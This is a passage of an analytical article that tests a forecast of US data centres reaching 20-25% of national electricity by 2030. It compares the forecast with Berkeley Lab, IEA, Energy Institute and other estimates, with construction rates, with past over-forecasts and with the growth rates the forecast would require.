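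For forecasts based on chip sales, efficiency per task matters only indirectly. Liebreich gives an example from Nvidia's chief executive, in which training a large model took 4 megawatts with new chips and 15 with the previous generation, but each new chip drew 70% more power. A company that buys the same number of new chips and keeps them busy uses more electricity, however much more work they do. Efficiency can lower Berkeley Lab's 12% only if companies buy fewer chips or leave them idle more often.

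As for the 25%, Haas made it conditional on efficiency not improving. Lovins is disputing the condition, and Haas might well agree with him.

The last boom ended partly because of efficiency gains that operators can't repeat. Liebreich says average PUE, a measure of cooling and other overheads, fell from 2.7 in 2007 to 1.5 in 2021. That cut the electricity needed to run a given set of servers by 44%. Berkeley Lab forecasts a PUE of 1.36 for 2030, and eliminating all overheads from that level would save only about 26%.

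### Earlier false alarms

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that it was reasonable to expect half the electric grid to power "the digital-Internet economy" within a decade. Latitude Media's *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth* recounts how a Berkeley Lab team including Koomey debunked the claim. Lovins, who attributes a similar claim to the coal industry, says top officials believed it and that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants.

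Data centres still used less than 2% of US electricity in 2011. Huber and Mills were counting more than data centres, but their forecast was too high even by a broader measure. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), a summary of a guide for regulators, estimates that all computing used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024.

Liebreich lists later forecasts that proved too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that data centres' electricity use might double by 2011, from about 1.5% of the US total, but their share barely grew. In 2015 two Huawei researchers forecast that data centres worldwide could use up to 1,700 TWh by 2022. That upper figure was five to seven times the IEA's later estimate of 240 to 340 TWh for that year.

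Koomey and colleagues gathered the forecasts of 14 utilities and grid operators, covering about three quarters of US generation, and found that projections typically exceeded what happened between 2009 and 2023. This is better evidence than a list of famous mistakes, because nobody compiles the forecasts that turned out about right.

The 2023 forecasts of about 2.4% growth a year have been nearly right so far, though they were unusually high and looked the most suspicious in early 2025. Koomey's own figures show that US electricity use grew 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025.

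The guide also suggests testing forecasts against past growth. Data centres' electricity use grew by about 16% a year between 2000 and 2005, and the guide says it is doubtful that a much bigger industry could grow that fast for long. The IEA's forecast for 2030 would require growth of about 15% a year from 2024, just below that rate. Berkeley Lab's would require 22%, and Haas's 31 to 42%.

This objection therefore also applies to 12%, though much less strongly than to 25%. The 2000–2005 rate is not a firm upper limit either. Koomey's 2026 summary puts data centres at about 2% of US electricity in 2020 and 4.4% in 2023, which implies growth of roughly 30% a year. The starting figure is rounded and the period is only three years, but Haas's forecast would require similar or faster growth for six years in a row.

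### Checking Liebreich's estimate against construction

Liebreich thought the IEA was too cautious and most private forecasters were too excitable. He expected US data-centre capacity to grow by around 30 GW by 2030. If that figure refers to connection capacity, and data centres use 50% of it on average, the growth would add about 131 TWh of demand a year and raise data centres' share of US electricity to nearly 8%.

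His estimate now looks low. PJM alone expects up to about 30 GW, although its forecast could also prove too high. Construction is a firmer guide. Six years at the record pace of 7.1 GW a year would add 43 GW, but at 50% use that would bring the total to only about 380 TWh, or 9% of US electricity if other load stayed flat.

The same sum shows how much faster construction would have to go to meet the higher forecasts:

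| 2030 outcome | New connections needed each year, at 50% use | Multiple of the 7.1 GW record |
|---|---|---|
| Liebreich's 30 GW | 5 GW | 0.7 |
| Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh | 17.4 GW | 2.5 |
| 20% share, other load flat | 30 GW | 4 |
| 25% share, other load flat | 42 GW | 6 |

Data centres could need fewer grid connections if they used each one more fully or generated their own power. At 70% use, Berkeley Lab's forecast would require about 12 GW of new connections a year, and a 25% share of US electricity would require about 30 GW. Local opposition, however, makes new data centres harder to build. Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, counts community acceptance among the industry's serious challenges, and in July 2026 New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale (very large) data centres.

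## How much electricity US data centres use so far

Nobody has metered the electricity use of all US data centres. Every national figure, including the 192 TWh for 2024, is an estimate.

Utilities report their sales to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), but they generally sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport. Most data centres count as commercial, alongside offices, shops and hospitals. The EIA's long-term projections also place them in the commercial sector, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026). Operators could provide separate figures for data centres, but they are "loath to disclose" what each site uses, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026).

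Utility sales also miss electricity generated on site. A data centre with its own gas turbines may buy little or nothing from a utility. The IEA has tracked such projects by satellite and found a large number, mostly in the US. Many are at an early stage, so the amount missing from sales figures is probably small today, though it may not be by 2030. Berkeley Lab's method avoids this problem because a server uses the same electricity whoever generates it.

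### The EIA's attempts to survey data centres

The EIA has struggled to get information from the industry. For a pilot study published in 2021, it approached 50 data centres and heard back from nine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose large computing facilities also use a lot of electricity. Kearney reports for Reuters that the survey stopped after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

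In March 2026 the EIA began three more voluntary pilot surveys, asking 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC about the energy use of at least one data centre each (EIA, 2026). The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which wants compulsory reporting, complained that the pilots reach only a fraction of US data centres. It quoted the EIA as planning a mandatory survey once the pilots finished.

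On 27 November 2026, the EIA proposed an annual national survey of all data centres designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The survey would have about 1,400 respondents by the agency's estimate, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The first round, in 2027, would collect figures for 2026. On the same timetable, the 2030 figures needed to settle Haas's forecast would be collected in 2031.

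The proposal leaves open whether data centres would have to answer, which matters because only nine out of 50 replied before. Congress may have provided another way to collect the data. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to add computing sites to the form on which utilities report their sales.

### Berkeley Lab's and the IEA's estimates

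Until the survey happens, Berkeley Lab's count of servers is the most detailed substitute. In December 2024 the lab estimated that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity, excluding cryptocurrency mining. Smith and colleagues have since revised that figure down. They estimate 192 TWh for 2024, which is 14% more than their new estimate for 2023, so the 2023 figure must be about 168 TWh, or 4.2%.

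The revision has two causes. Market researchers have lowered their figures for graphics chips shipped in 2023 and 2024. Berkeley Lab had also assumed that AI servers answering users' requests ran at 40% of capacity on average, but industry experts told the team that the true figure was probably much lower. The 8 TWh change is small, but it came more than two years after the end of the year it applies to, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 could easily change by more.

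Smith and colleagues' model puts US data centres' electricity use at about 234 TWh in 2025, up 22% from 2024 and equal to 5.6% of US electricity. The 2025 figure is partly a forecast because their shipment data stop after the third quarter. For 2026, the model projects a further 29% rise to about 302 TWh, or 7% of US electricity.

Ritchie reports that the IEA puts data centres' share of US electricity in 2025 at 5%, which is a rounded figure. The IEA says US electricity demand grew by 2% that year and that data centres accounted for around half of the increase, which works out at roughly 41 TWh. Its earlier projections imply that data centres used about 185 TWh in 2024, so its figure for 2025 should be near 226 TWh, or 5.4%. This is close to Berkeley Lab's 234 TWh, but the IEA used Berkeley Lab's method, so the two estimates could share mistakes.

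Utility sales offer a more independent check. The EIA reports that commercial customers used 2.9% more electricity in 2025 and forecasts a further 3.7% increase in 2026, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The EIA expects these customers to use 1,557 TWh in 2026, so the increases are about 42 TWh in 2025 and 56 TWh in 2026.

In Berkeley Lab's model, data centres' electricity use grows by 42 TWh in 2025, the same as the growth in sales to the whole commercial sector. Both figures can be right if other commercial customers, such as offices and shops, used about as much as the year before. The figures fit less well in 2026, when data centre use grows by 68 TWh in the model but commercial sales grow by only 56 TWh. Other commercial customers may be using less, utilities may class some new data centres as industrial, or more of the new sites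 may be generating their own power. Otherwise, the model's 302 TWh for 2026 is a little high, and about 290 TWh would be closer. Sales growth can only test the model's year-to-year increases, not its totals.

### Why some estimates are higher

BloombergNEF estimates that data centres use 5.9% of US electricity, or about 250 TWh at 2025 levels of demand. Different assumptions about how heavily servers are used could explain the small gap between that and Berkeley Lab's figure for 2025.

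The International Data Center Authority, an industry group, estimates that US data centres use 29.2 GW, or 6% of the country's electricity. The percentage is right only if 29.2 GW is their average draw, which comes to 256 TWh a year. If it were their capacity, they would use only 128 to 153 TWh, because EPRI's figures suggest that data centres drew half to three fifths of their capacity in 2024. That would be less than Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023. The 29.2 GW therefore looks more like an average draw, and as an average it is only about 9% above Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2025.

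The estimate from the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, is much further from the others. *Data centers use more power in the US*, by McCarthy, reports that the institute's annual statistical review puts US data centres' electricity use at nearly 313 TWh in 2025, which would be 7.4% of the US total.

Cryptocurrency mining could account for part of the difference, if the Energy Institute counts it. To explain all of it, miners would have to use around 80 TWh a year, a third as much as all other US data centres combined. The review's world total suggests a broader cause. The US share is nearly 40%, so the world total must be close to 800 TWh, while the IEA's growth figures (17%, or 70 TWh) imply about 480 TWh. The Energy Institute's estimate is therefore even further above the IEA's outside the US than inside it. A wider definition of a data centre would produce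 this pattern, and so would treating capacity as consumption. EPRI put US computing capacity at 35 to 44 GW in 2024, and 35 GW running at full power all year would use 307 TWh, close to the Energy Institute's 313 TWh. This explanation is only a guess, but the Energy Institute's figure is best treated as an upper limit.

A study led by Harvard researchers has a much lower figure because it counts only hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. The researchers located 403 of them and estimated from their power capacity that they use 82 TWh a year, or about 2% of US electricity, according to Fortune. The total also leaves out any large sites the researchers could not verify.

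| Estimate | Year | US data-centre use | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, as first published | 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% |
| Smith and colleagues, revised | 2023 | About 168 TWh | About 4.2% |
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% |
| IEA | 2025 | About 226 TWh | Roughly 5% |
| Smith and colleagues, partly forecast | 2025 | About 234 TWh | About 5.6% |
| BloombergNEF | – | About 250 TWh | 5.9% |
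| International Data Center Authority | – | 256 TWh (29.2 GW all year) | 6% |
| Energy Institute | 2025 | Nearly 313 TWh | About 7.4% |
| Smith and colleagues, forecast | 2026 | About 302 TWh | About 7% |

### Total US demand

Haas's forecast is a share of US electricity, so it also depends on total demand. The IEA puts growth in total US demand at 2.8% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, when the rate was more than three times the average of the previous decade. Koomey's figures are 2.1% and 2.4%, so growth was faster in 2025 than in 2024, but the two-year totals are close, at 4.9% for the IEA and 4.6% for Koomey. Data centres contributed to this growth, but so did the winter of 2025, which was colder than the one before and increased the use of electric heating.

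The newest totals come from the EIA's November 2026 outlook. The US used 4,216 TWh in 2025 and is expected to use 4,306 TWh in 2026 (up 2.1%) and 4,370 TWh in 2027 (up 1.5%), as reported by 吳 (2026) in *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高*. Some of this year's increase is again due to weather. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) attributes the record output of US power plants to a hot summer as well as to commercial customers.

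These totals make NERC's forecast of about 5,500 TWh in 2030 even harder to believe. If the EIA is right about 2027, demand would have to grow by 8% a year for the following three years to reach that level.

### Places that have already reached Haas's range

According to Ritchie, data centres used 25% of Virginia's electricity in 2023, and some less certain projections put the share since then as high as 40%. Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, estimates that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia business sold in 2025.

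Oregon is close behind. Data centres' share of the state's electricity rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, Fortune reports, citing an analysis for the state by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia. The analysts associated data centres with about 96% of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025. In Ireland, data centres use more than 20% of the country's electricity, which is within Haas's range.

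Grids can run with data centres using 20 to 25% of their electricity, but Virginia, Oregon and Ireland reached that share by housing computers that serve people elsewhere. The US as a whole has much less room to do this, since it already accounts for nearly half of the world's data-centre electricity use on the IEA's figures. Even Oregon took ten years to go from 3% to 23%, while Haas's forecast has the whole country going from about 4% to at least 20% in six.

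### How fast data centres would have to grow

The growth rate needed to reach a given share follows from present use, the amount required in 2030 and the number of years left:

annual growth = (use required in 2030 ÷ use now)^(1 ÷ years left) − 1

Data centre use would have to grow by 31 to 42% a year from 192 TWh in 2024 to reach Haas's range by 2030. The table repeats the calculation for later starting years. In the "flat" columns, other load stays at its level in the starting year. In the other two, it rises to the 4,820 TWh that NERC's forecast implies.

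| Starting point | 20% share, other load flat | 25% share, other load flat | 20% share, other load at 4,820 TWh | 25% share, other load at 4,820 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 TWh in 2024 (Smith and colleagues) | 31% | 38% | 36% | 42% |
| 234 TWh in 2025 (Smith and colleagues) | 34% | 41% | 39% | 47% |
| 313 TWh in 2025 (Energy Institute) | 26% | 33% | 31% | 39% |
| 302 TWh in 2026 (Smith and colleagues) | 35% | 45% | 41% | 52% |

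The annual growth needed to reach Haas's forecast has risen since 2024 because data centres' electricity use has grown too slowly. Use grew by about 22% in 2025, when even the easiest case in the table required 31%. Berkeley Lab's model forecasts 29% growth in 2026, the fastest in its forecast but still below the required rate. After 2026, it forecasts growth of 21% a year.

Data centre electricity use worldwide grew more slowly still in 2025, at 17%. If US use grew at that rate from 234 TWh, it would reach about 510 TWh in 2030, or 11% of US electricity, assuming other demand stayed flat. At 22% a year, it would reach 14%. Five years of 29% growth would bring it to about 17%.

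The Energy Institute's figure of 313 TWh is the most favourable to Haas's forecast because it is the highest estimate of present use. If use grew from there by 29% a year, data centres would reach 22% of US electricity in 2030, which is within his range. But this calculation combines the highest estimate of present use with the fastest growth rate from a different model. In the Energy Institute's own data, data centres' electricity use worldwide grew by 59% between 2022 and 2025, or about 17% a year. At that rate, US data centres would use about 15% of the country's electricity in 2030.

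The flat columns are probably more accurate than the other two. The EIA expects total US electricity use to rise by 154 TWh between 2025 and 2027. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, data centres would account for about 130 TWh of that, leaving very little growth for anything else.

The same outlook is a problem for Haas's forecast even on the easier terms. To be on course for 20% in 2030, data centres would have to add about 185 TWh between 2025 and 2027, or 180 TWh starting from the Energy Institute's figure. Both amounts are more than the EIA expects the whole country to add, so either all other customers would have to cut their combined use or the EIA's forecast for next year would have to be badly wrong.
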